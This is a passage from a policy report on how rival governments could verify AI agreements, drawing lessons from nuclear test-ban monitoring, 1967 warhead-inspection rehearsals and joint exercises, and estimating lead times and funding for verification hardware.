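| First | 1984 | Summaries, mostly over the world weather service's communication links | Experimental centres in up to four cities |
| Second | 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
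| Third | 1995–2000 | Continuous data, eventually from more than 200 facilities | One prototype centre in Arlington |

More than 50 countries took part in the third test. The test started with seismic data and later added underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The Arlington centre published details of 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day, and trained analysts from many countries. Its software then moved to the permanent centre in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002.

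The treaty negotiations lasted only from 1994 to 1996. Negotiators drew heavily on the group's work, and many of its members advised them. On 10 September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. More than 90 per cent of these 337 facilities are running, according to a factsheet from CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that operates the network. The organisation has nearly 300 staff and costs about $130 million a year. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

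The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Until the treaty enters into force, no government can use its strongest tool, an on-site inspection.

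A dispute in 2026 showed why inspections matter. In February the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. A US official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. China denied the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images that supported or disproved the US claim. Inspectors might have found more if the treaty had been in force and they had visited the site soon after the event.

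Governments had also been slow to act on an earlier treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990, after years of argument, a joint experiment in 1988 and new verification protocols. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Bush administration then said it would need an undefined period of implementation before considering further limits.

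### The missile treaty that used earlier research

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more successful example of early preparation. It banned all American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and was the first US treaty to let each country's inspectors work on the other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that researchers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject, so the methods were available when the politics changed. This preparation had an important effect, but "only after a period of latency". Toivanen argues that such methods can also shape what negotiators ask for, reassure the public and help manage tensions once a treaty is in force.

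Scher and Thiergart cite this study when they suggest that good verification could be a catalyst for AI agreements. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the research was ready when governments wanted a treaty, but did not by itself make them want one. The INF Treaty is also a single case that ended in an agreement, so it cannot show how often early research goes unused.

### Lessons for AI verification

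Thirty-seven years passed between Project Vela and the 1996 treaty, but building equipment took only a small part of that time. The first standard station opened within two years, and the Group of Scientific Experts published its design less than two years after first meeting. Computers and communications improved greatly in the following 18 years, but much of the delay was political. AI verification would not necessarily take as long.

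The two years of treaty negotiations may be a better guide for funders. The group could begin a full-scale test in January 1995 because it had already run two smaller ones, built a network of experts and agreed on how to exchange data. A team that started from nothing in 1994 would probably have had little to offer before the talks ended. If governments suddenly decide they want an AI agreement, they too may have only a short time to choose from the methods that already work.

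The group also had a mandate from governments on both sides, which AI researchers still mostly lack. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how researchers from the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, and the team includes researchers from China and the West. A paper can start such work, but the Geneva group's reports went directly to the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty.

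Sharing data made the seismic network easier to trust. All member states receive the same recordings, and each state, rather than the organisation in Vienna, decides whether another has broken the treaty. AI companies cannot share their training records in this way, but they could run workloads invented for shared tests on a cluster that holds no secrets. Chinese and American researchers could then analyse the same measurements and try to defeat the same verification devices.

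Uses outside arms control helped the network survive by giving governments a reason to keep paying for it while they disagree about the treaty. Its data support tsunami warnings and research on earthquakes, climate and whales, and they helped governments track radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Norwegian array's data link also made NORSAR, in 1973, the first site outside the United States on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

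Some AI verification tools could attract money in the same way. DiFR and FlashProve already help customers check which model a company is running, and exact re-runs could help engineers find faults. The risk is that commercial products will be designed with commercial opponents in mind, as confidential computing was. The American seismograph network carried a different risk, because its instruments were useful to science but host countries had reason to feel misled about their purpose. Chinese data centre operators would be even less likely to accept an American device under similar doubts about its purpose.

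### Where the comparison breaks down

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that other countries can detect without the testing country's consent. Norway could record Soviet tests from its own territory, and seismologists had decades of real tests to practise on. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, so outsiders cannot tell from abroad what the chips are computing. In this respect, AI verification is closer to verification of the INF Treaty, which depended on inspectors that each side had agreed to admit.

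Seismologists could also practice on earthquakes. The network had to detect, locate and identify dozens of them every day, so its operators could measure its performance without waiting for a violation. AI researchers can measure false alarms on compliant workloads, but they have to invent the violations they test, and a state may devise ones that are harder to detect.

Each improvement in seismology kept its value because the physics of explosions does not change. In AI, by contrast, the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, and developers keep changing their chips and training methods. A network tap built for 2026 links, or a checking program that imitates how today's chips round numbers, may be out of date before it is needed for an agreement. Funders would therefore have to pay to develop these tools and then to keep them current, possibly for years.

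## Trial inspections and joint exercises

An exercise tests whether people can carry out a whole inspection with a device in somebody else's building, while a laboratory test shows only whether the device works when its builders run it. During an exercise, the host may refuse to open a room that inspectors need to see, or a procedure that looked clear on paper may prove unworkable. A compliant site may also trigger a false alarm, and inspectors may learn secrets that nobody realised were visible.

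### Real and fake warheads in 1967

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Each country would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons while inspectors watched. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a rehearsal at four American weapons plants between June and October 1967. American military officers played the foreign inspectors. They examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, and had to say which were which. Different teams had different levels of access:

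| What inspectors could use | Correct calls | Fakes recognised | Classified items revealed (some counted twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the outside, with measurements | 48% | 3% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and a Geiger counter | 68% | 40% | 41 |
| Also more precise radiation detectors | 75% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray pictures | 80% | 62% | 112 |

The X-rays were not worth using, since they raised the share of correct judgments by five percentage points but nearly doubled the number of secrets exposed. Inspectors also judged about one in eleven real weapons to be fake, partly by guessing, and under a treaty each of those judgments would have been a false accusation.

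The next step, checking the uranium and plutonium from the weapons, went much worse. The inspectors used the host's laboratories, where technicians secretly swapped materials and altered the instruments. Inspectors caught only seven of 187 falsified operations, and they caught most of those because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. A team of three professional scientists caught none. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed a laboratory under their complete control. The same reasoning applies to re-running AI workloads and supports giving the verifier its own computer in the auditing environment.

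Some secrets leaked in ways that a test of the radiation detectors would not have uncovered. The length of an antenna on the outside of one weapon revealed its radar frequency. Tools and shipping containers showed the dimensions of hidden parts. In a work area that staff had already cleaned, one team picked up a speck of radioactive material whose composition was classified. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a wiring diagram on a wall or the number of cables entering a rack.

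The agency recommended a purpose-built facility, covers to hide revealing features, and another full rehearsal by Americans before any foreign inspector arrived. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, agreed about the facility but doubted the test's value. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), they had expected few surprises, and the government had already decided that it didn't matter whether the weapons were real as long as the promised uranium was transferred. That is a fair criticism of the warhead test but not of the laboratory test, because a cheat could make the uranium look up to 5 per cent richer than it was and so fall short of what was promised.

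### A false alarm in Nevada

The Soviet Union and the United States used a joint experiment in 1988 to settle how to measure each other's nuclear tests, which their 1974 treaty limited to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration distrusted seismic estimates and preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

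Each country exploded a bomb at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both sides were present with their own equipment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method the Americans distrusted, had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how American officials then insisted that the test had been below the limit.

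The officials were probably right. They had claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could give any reading from about 108 to 182 kilotons. But a reading over the limit looks like a violation unless both sides have agreed on a margin of error. The 1974 treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and an AI agreement with a training limit would need a similar rule. A month after the Nevada reading, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments would have found it harder to ignore the awkward result if they had defined success beforehand.

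The experiment helped the two countries agree on verification procedures, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The experiment also let scientists from their weapons laboratories work together for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered that contact the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

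Van der Vink and Paine are less enthusiastic. CORRTEX requires a hole beside a test that the host has announced, so it can't detect a secret one. A former Pentagon official wrote that opponents of a complete test ban saw this as a virtue, because work on CORRTEX took time away from monitoring a ban. A joint AI trial that only re-ran declared work could have the same effect, and both governments could call it a success without learning anything about finding hidden chips.

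### Exercises between invented countries

In exercises with Britain, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state called "Torland", and Britain played a state without nuclear weapons called "Luvania". In December 2008 the two teams negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to see, and in June 2009 Luvania's inspectors monitored the dismantling of an imaginary warhead. The visit included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). An information barrier takes readings from a radiation detector and displays only an agreed result. An auditing environment for AI would similarly limit what inspectors see to an agreed result.

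Norway, a non-nuclear state, could take part because neither it nor Britain had to risk revealing a real weapon design. In the 2010 exercise, Britain played the nuclear state, and the teams paid more attention to how safety and security rules restrict inspectors. Research on access and on information barriers continued after the exercises, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in the process as a third area of work.

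Confidence was also a problem for the United States and Britain, which staged their own exercise in 2010 and 2011 as the fictional countries "Tachonia" and "Avalonia". *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides negotiated which instruments to use and how to use them, then monitored the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that confidence in an inspection "could be easily disrupted". The United States and China should expect greater difficulty, because the participants in this exercise were close allies pretending to be strangers.

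The cheapest kind of exercise is a tabletop discussion. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met for six days in the Russian city of Snezhinsk to talk through inspections under the nuclear test ban. One aim, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, was to identify treaty provisions that the two sides might read differently. Officials could do the same now with a draft AI agreement. They might find, for example, that they disagree about whether a chip awaiting repair counts as switched off, or whether fine-tuning an approved model creates a new model that needs its own approval.

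### Tests of AI models with secret questions

For AI, researchers have mostly rehearsed task 1B, checking whether a declared model has the required properties. In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The public model GPT-2 stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for a secret test from the institute. The trial used both on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud with confidential computing switched on. Each side reviewed and approved the code before it ran, and the system released only the agreed result.

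The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) therefore identifies the time people need to agree on a computation as the main thing to reduce. The test code also showed the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable for a commercial model. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today". The trial involved one chip and nothing worth stealing, so it only weakly supports this claim.

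A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the benchmark developer MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

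The software lets each side black out parts of its code. It then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. This did not fully work for Gemini, which depends on Google's own functions. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so some code went uninspected, and AVERI accepted this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also acknowledges that Google's services signed and verified the statement of what software was running.

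Google also ran the data centre, and researchers with physical access have extracted signing keys from Intel processors like the one used. The evaluators' questions were therefore well protected from accidentally entering Google's training data, but not from a determined attempt by Google to read them. This protection is good enough for a benchmark but not for a treaty between rivals. NIST's plans for evaluations with OpenMined's software also concern voluntary standards, not treaties.

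National AI institutes have also tested models together. In one exercise, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. UK AISI says the main purpose was to study the testing methods, because small changes in method can greatly change the results. Under an agreement, two governments could therefore run what they believe is the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it passed. They would first have to settle the exact procedure, including the instructions given to the model and the number of attempts.

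None of these tests placed inspectors in a data centre or a tap on its cables, and everyone involved was cooperating.

### From a prototype to a trial between rivals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies or collaboration between AI institutes. The precedents suggest an order for them, starting where failure costs least:

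| Stage | Question | What to measure | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a prototype | Can a capable team defeat the device unnoticed? | Share of attacks detected; cost of each success; data extracted | Attackers with the full design have no undetected method left that designers can't block |
| Trial at one company | Does it work on real traffic? | Share of staged violations caught; false alarms; hours of lost service | Inspectors catch nearly all staged violations, and false alarms and downtime stay below limits set beforehand |
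| Trial between allies | Can two governments agree on access and verdicts? | The same, plus secrets recovered by inspectors and days needed to resolve an alarm | Both accept the equipment, and every staged alarm ends in an agreed finding |
| Trial between rivals on unimportant hardware | Does each side trust the results? | The same, with each side calculating its own figures | The two sets of figures agree within a margin set beforehand |

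Leaks are the hardest of these to measure, because a host doesn't know what inspectors noticed. In 1967, specialists accompanied the inspectors and listed every classified item on view. The inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs contained only 56 per cent of those items, so a host that relied on those records would have missed nearly half of what it had exposed. An AI trial could use the same method and add planted secrets, such as false customer names or an invented layer size. Inspectors would try to recover as many of these secrets as they could, by any means short of openly breaking the equipment, and the host would count the ones they recovered.

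Allies should also stage false alarms without telling the inspectors. A referee could flip a few bits in an accurate record and watch how the two governments handle the mismatch. Cankaya's design still lacks a procedure for distinguishing error from malice, and these exercises would test one once it is written.

Rivals could run a trial with old chips, a public model and invented requests, so that a leak would do no harm. But neither side would have much reason to reveal its best attacks, so a trial in which no attack succeeded would provide little evidence of how well the equipment protects real secrets. That evidence has to come mainly from the first stage. A trial between rivals is more useful for exposing disagreements about who may touch a device, who supplies spare parts and what happens when a reading is over the limit.

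A drawback of this order is that Chinese engineers would have good reason to treat the equipment as American if they first saw it after American companies and allied governments had finished testing it. The mutually trusted research that Shih and colleagues discuss would therefore have to begin in the first stage, with Chinese researchers examining the design and trying to break it. The two governments could hold tabletop exercises before any prototype exists.

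### A mock inspection of 1,600 chips

Suppose a company lends a cluster of 1,600 H100s for 60 days. The cluster processes real or invented requests, a tap records the traffic, and inspectors re-run a random sample each day. On 30 days chosen by a referee, a red team uses 1 per cent of the computing for its own training and disguises that work in the records as customer requests. That is the output of 16 chips, the most that the draft agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored. The other 30 days are honest, because otherwise the inspectors could get a perfect score by reporting a violation every day. The inspectors don't know how many days are dishonest.

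How many records they should check depends on how often a check exposes a false record. Multiplying that rate by the 1 per cent gives the chance that any one check finds something, and the usual sampling formula gives the rest. (Inspectors pick records in proportion to the computing they represent.)

| False records that a check exposes | Daily checks for a 95% chance of catching the red team |
|---|---|
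| All | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 4%, roughly as in the 1967 laboratories | 7,488 |

Nobody knows what share of the false records they check inspectors would expose in AI inspections, and a main purpose of the exercise is to find out. The referee knows which records are false, so he or she can count how many the checks expose. If inspectors check 1,000 records a day, they will examine about 300 false ones over the 30 dishonest days. If they expose 240 of those, the detection rate is about 80 per cent, give or take 5 points.

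One thousand checks a day is also better than 373 for judging the whole system. With 373 checks, a sound system that catches the red team on 95 per cent of dishonest days has only a 21 per cent chance of catching it on all 30, so it would probably fail a test that requires a perfect score. With 1,000 checks, an 80 per cent rate gives a 99 per cent chance of a perfect score. A perfect score shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system catches this kind of cheating on at least nine days in ten.

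The 30 honest days measure how often the software raises false alarms. If 30,000 checks produce none, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000. At 1,000 checks a day, that could still mean a false accusation about every ten days. To show that false alarms come less than once a year, the software would have to process about 1.1 million honest records without a false alarm. Honest records are plentiful, so the company could run most of those checks before the inspectors arrive.

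On some days, the red team should also be allowed to bypass the records, by using an unlisted cable or running hidden work on chips that the records show as idle. Sampling the records would not catch this. Inspectors would have to find the cable or notice the extra power, and power readings are too imprecise to rule out hidden work as small as 1 per cent. The referee should report the score for each method of cheating separately, because a good average could conceal one method that always works. Results from the later days should count most, because the technicians in the 1967 test got better at deceiving inspectors as it went on, and a state would have practised before the first inspection.

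## How long each technique would take to be ready

A company could lend its chips for a 60-day mock inspection next month, but the inspectors would have no finished tap or auditing computers to use. Negotiators can rely only on equipment that exists when they need it, so funders need to know how long each technique will take to be ready.

Most published lead times apply only to narrower cases. Scher and Thiergart, who give the most detailed set, estimate how long governments would need to design and introduce each measure in an emergency. They assume that the political will already exists, so technical research takes up most of that time. The table below ranks techniques by how much of each one exists and works today, so some rank below others that have longer lead times.

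| Technique | What exists now | Published lead time | Source and date | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of declared chips | Switches and power meters | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspectors get access |
| Inspections and cameras | Standard equipment, but no AI inspectorate | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspectors get access |
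| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | "Comparatively" quick | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Staff can talk safely |
| Satellite searches | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Sites are large and undisguised |
| Chip registry | Partial public catalogues | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Owners report the chips they already have |
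| Limits on links between groups of chips | A prototype for one tray | 1–2 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | No hidden links |
| Location by signal delay | Nvidia's private demonstration | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Nobody extracts the chip's key |
| Network taps and similar devices | Commercial parts and a full design | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Focused effort on simple devices |
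| The same, with an auditing environment | No complete prototype | Weeks or months to deploy | Cankaya, 2026 | A design target that needs existing supply chains |
| Re-running samples | Exact re-runs of inference on Nvidia chips | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Neutral data centre | Nothing built | 1–6 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Guards can make up for insecure chips, or new chips arrive |
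| Tamper-evident enclosure | Early products without public attack tests | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | A minimal design |
| Secure processor fitted to existing chips | A prototype that only limits bandwidth | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Installers can find and handle the chips |
| Proofs of training | Proofs of single steps | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Researchers solve 13 open problems |
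| New secure chips | Commercial versions that a state could break | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Includes the time to replace older chips |
| Operation counters inside chips | No working prototype | 1.5–4 years, then 4 more to spread | Ansari, April 2026 | Leading chipmakers do the work |

Several of these estimates are less reliable than they look. Scher and Thiergart give one to three years for a secure processor fitted to existing chips, and two to five years for the full FlexHEG design. But they allow one to two years to develop the secure processor and another year to manufacture and fit it, which adds up to two to three years, so the low estimate of one year looks too short. The estimate for operation counters is also older than its date suggests, because Ansari took it from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues.

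The shortest lead times leave out the most work, including parts of installation. Cankaya sets "weeks or months" as a design requirement, but lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions. Harack and colleagues think simple monitoring devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but say many questions remain about the time and cost of installing them at scale.

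Harack and colleagues think governments could have a complete system for verifying rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They rate such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of work. After the same period, they rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies only as "maybe" verifiable, and they expect verifiability of detailed rules on AI weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

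### The 2024 estimates two years later

By Scher and Thiergart's estimates, everything with a lead time of up to two years would exist by now if governments had started work when the estimates were published. No government made an effort on the scale they assumed, so the missing items don't prove the estimates wrong. Comparing the estimates with what exists today does show how far each technique has come without an emergency.

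Registries, inspections and cameras should have been ready by November 2025. The equipment was already available, but there is still no international registry and no AI inspectorate. The best public catalogue gives no location for most of the world's leading AI chips. Satellite searches work roughly as estimated, within the limits in the table.

Limits on links between groups of chips would have been due last month, but the prototype covers only a single tray and is well short of a system that inspectors could rely on in a data centre.

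Location by signal delay is the only technique that arrived earlier than estimated. It was expected to take two to four years, which meant November 2026 at the earliest, but Nvidia had demonstrated working software by December 2025. That version may be good enough to catch smugglers, but a treaty would also need keys that a state can't extract.

The secure processor is due between November 2025 and November 2027, but Ansari still classed it as a research project in April 2026. It looks very unlikely that a complete device will have been built and survived a serious attack within the next eleven months. New secure chips are due by November 2029.

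Location checks probably moved fastest because American politicians wanted to stop chip smuggling, which gave Nvidia a reason to build them that was unrelated to a treaty. Companies have had no similar reason to build techniques that only an arms control inspector would buy.

### Steps between a design and a working system

**Design** takes months for a simple device and years for an AI chip. Harack and colleagues point out that monitoring devices don't need the most advanced factories, so the two governments could have them made in an older factory and watch the production together. A new AI chip with better security would take at least two years to develop and test, according to Scher and Thiergart.

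**Attack testing** is the hardest step to schedule, because the designers have to revise the device if testers find a serious flaw. Testing takes at least a year if attackers get as much time as a state would have. For chips, Scher and Thiergart allow one to four years for inspectors to evaluate the design and check that finished samples match it.

**Manufacture and installation** depend on how many devices the system needs. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions, and thought that making sensors for them could take many months or a couple of years. The public count has since reached 20.2 million. Suppose that a thousand teams each fit ten devices a day:

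| One device for each | Devices needed | Time to fit them all |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 20.2 million | 5.5 years |
| Tray of 4 chips | 5 million | 17 months |
| Rack of 72 chips | 281,000 | 4 weeks |
| Pod of 256 chips | 79,000 | 8 days |

A tap for a whole pod would probably take longer to fit than a device for one chip, so the real differences would be smaller. Even so, Cankaya's target of weeks or months is plausible for taps on pods, once factories have made them, but not for a device on every chip. Fast installation therefore conflicts with security, because small enclosures are much better at exposing hidden training but there are many more of them to install.

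Installers would at least have few owners to deal with for most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. The other 29 per cent includes the chips American inspectors would most want to monitor, which belong to Chinese companies.

**Mutual acceptance** can take longer than all the engineering. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for the processors that turn light signals into bits takes years, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them. Letting each side check the results on its own equipment avoids some of that work, but the two sides still have to agree on who may enter the building and what counts as a failed check. Diplomacy has no set time limit, and 37 years passed between Project Vela and the treaty banning nuclear tests.

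Much of this work can overlap. Separate teams can develop the tap, the auditing environment and the enclosure at the same time, and experts from both countries can examine the designs during development. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and install cameras while diplomats negotiate the text and before any new device arrives.

The final attack test can't start until a device is finished. Factories could begin mass production before the test ends, but they might then have to scrap thousands of flawed devices.

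Suppose design takes a year, attack testing takes a year, manufacturing and installation together take another, and a joint trial takes six months. Done one after another, these steps take three and a half years. If attack testing starts on prototypes six months into design, and the joint trial uses the first devices from the factory, the total falls to two and a half years.

### Waiting for new chips to replace old ones

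Governments could skip some of the retrofitting if secure chips soon made up nearly all of the world's computing. Epoch AI reports that the computing added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, the total ever sold grows at the same rate. Chips sold before a given date then make up this share of the total *t* years later:

share = 1 / 2.5^*t*

The share falls much more slowly if sales stop growing. Under steady growth, a year's sales at the starting rate equal about 0.92 times everything sold before. If sales then stay at that rate, the share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + 0.92*t*).

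| Years after secure chips go on sale | Older chips' share if sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Older chips' share if sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |

(Both columns ignore chips that break or that owners scrap.) Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, so a further slowdown is quite possible.

Aarne and colleagues allow four years for secure chips to spread once they go on sale, and development time comes on top of that. If development takes 18 months to four years, as the estimate for operation counters suggests, and the total stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of older chips will be about 4 to 39 times its present size by the time the first secure chip is ready. After four more years of growth at that rate, the older chips would make up less than 3 per cent of the total.

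Older chips can provide a lot of computing power even when they are a small share of the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's computing power equalled more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. By January 2028 those chips would make up 16 per cent of the total, but they would be just as fast. One per cent of them, running at a fifth to a half of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 8 to 19 days. Inspectors would therefore still have to monitor the older chips, switch them off or see them destroyed.

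The calculation is also least helpful for the strictest agreements. If governments stopped AI chip production, no new chips would reduce the older chips' share of the total, and the only way to secure the older chips would be to add devices.

### What AI agents could speed up

There appears to be no published estimate of how much AI agents would shorten this work, but they should help most with software. For example, Cankaya says that speeding up the program that imitates chips' rounding is an engineering task that needs no new science. Agents could also write much of the software that screens records for violations.

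Formal proof is another good candidate. Cankaya argues that only formally verified logic can resist every kind of software attack, and that the trusted parts must therefore be very small. One precedent is TrustGuard, in which a simple processor checks the work of a complex, untrusted one before any output leaves. Its prototype has 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for a formal proof. An AI agent could write such a proof, and each government could check it with its own software, so neither would have to trust the agent. The proof would cover the design, but it would not show that the chip the factory delivered matched that design.

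Agents would also speed up attack testing, but they would help attackers of the finished system just as much. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification that resists highly capable AI. A device that passes its test in 2028 might need another test whenever a much stronger model appears. Scher and Thiergart also expect that automated research could make the computing needed for a given ability fall faster. The agreement might then have to cover more and smaller clusters before the equipment was ready.

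AI agents would speed up manufacturing, installation and negotiation much less than software and proofs. If software and proofs take one year of a three-year schedule, finishing them instantly would still leave two years of work.

### An agreement needed in one year

If governments decided now that they needed an agreement by December 2027, they would have to rely mostly on access. A possible schedule is:

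| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Both countries require owners to report their AI chips and any resales. Officials talk through a draft text in a tabletop exercise. Governments order cameras, seals and power meters. |
| 4–6 | Owners file their first declarations. Inspectors practise at one site in each country. Whistleblower channels open. |
| 7–9 | Inspectors count chips and put up cameras, starting at the largest sites. Owners move small clusters into fewer buildings. |
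| 10–12 | Operators cut links between groups of chips and rehearse a shutdown. Analysts compare the registry with sales records. |

This could support a shutdown of large data centres or a cap on the number of AI chips, but not an approved list of models. Engineers could test taps during the year, but the agreement shouldn't depend on them. It would be better to include a clause that lets the parties add devices later.

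The first three months of the schedule are the least realistic. Congress has had the Chip Security Act for 19 months without a final vote, and that bill covers only exported chips. The schedule works only if something frightens both governments into moving much faster.

### An agreement needed in four years

With a deadline of December 2030, governments could develop monitoring devices while they put the one-year measures in place as a fallback.

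| Year | Monitoring devices | New chips | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Teams from both countries design taps, auditing computers and enclosures, and attack early prototypes | Chipmakers start designing secure versions | They carry out the one-year schedule |
| 2028 | Attackers get finished devices and the full design; one company hosts a trial | Design and testing continue | Allies hold a joint trial |
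| 2029 | Factories produce the devices; installation begins at the largest sites | The first secure chips go on sale in the middle of the year | Rivals hold a trial on old chips |
| 2030 | Installation ends; operators measure false alarms | Older chips fall to about 25% of the total by December | Each side accepts or rejects the equipment |

The column for new chips is based on two and a half years of development and continued 2.5-fold growth. If development took 18 months, older chips would have fallen to 10 per cent by the deadline. If it took four years, the first secure chips would only just be going on sale then. An agreement in 2030 therefore can't rely on new chips, so the added devices have to work without them.

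If they did, the agreement could include an approved list of models, checked by re-running samples of inference at declared sites. A limit on training is less certain, because exact re-runs of training don't work reliably yet. A flaw found late in 2028 that required a new design would probably push installation past the deadline. Governments could decide in advance to exclude from the first agreement any device that hasn't passed an attack test by the end of 2028.

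Scher and Thiergart list six projects that have to begin well before an agreement needs them. Three of them would develop new equipment: FlexHEGs, a data centre that both sides trust, and chips that can run models but not train them. Two others would track existing chips and the supply chain for new ones, which would also help with a one-year deadline.

The last is protecting model weights from theft. If someone steals a copy of a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer monitor everyone who runs it, however good their equipment is. Protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, so the work might not be finished even on a four-year schedule.

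## Who funds and builds verification prototypes

The four-year schedule assumes that American and Chinese teams start designing devices in 2027. Today the work depends on a few small companies and research groups, and private donors have paid for much of it. The field is also young. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper that researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities published in 2020, a month before GPT-3 came out.

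### Grants from private donors

The most detailed public record of spending comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for wealthy donors. In 2024 it ran a round for FlexHEGs, the secure processors that would sit beside AI chips. Four advisers helped three donors divide $4.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put in $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with risks from AI) $1 million, and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the recommended grants:

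| Recipient | Amount | Main donor |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects, on security layers and standards) | $1,342,000 | Tallinn |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
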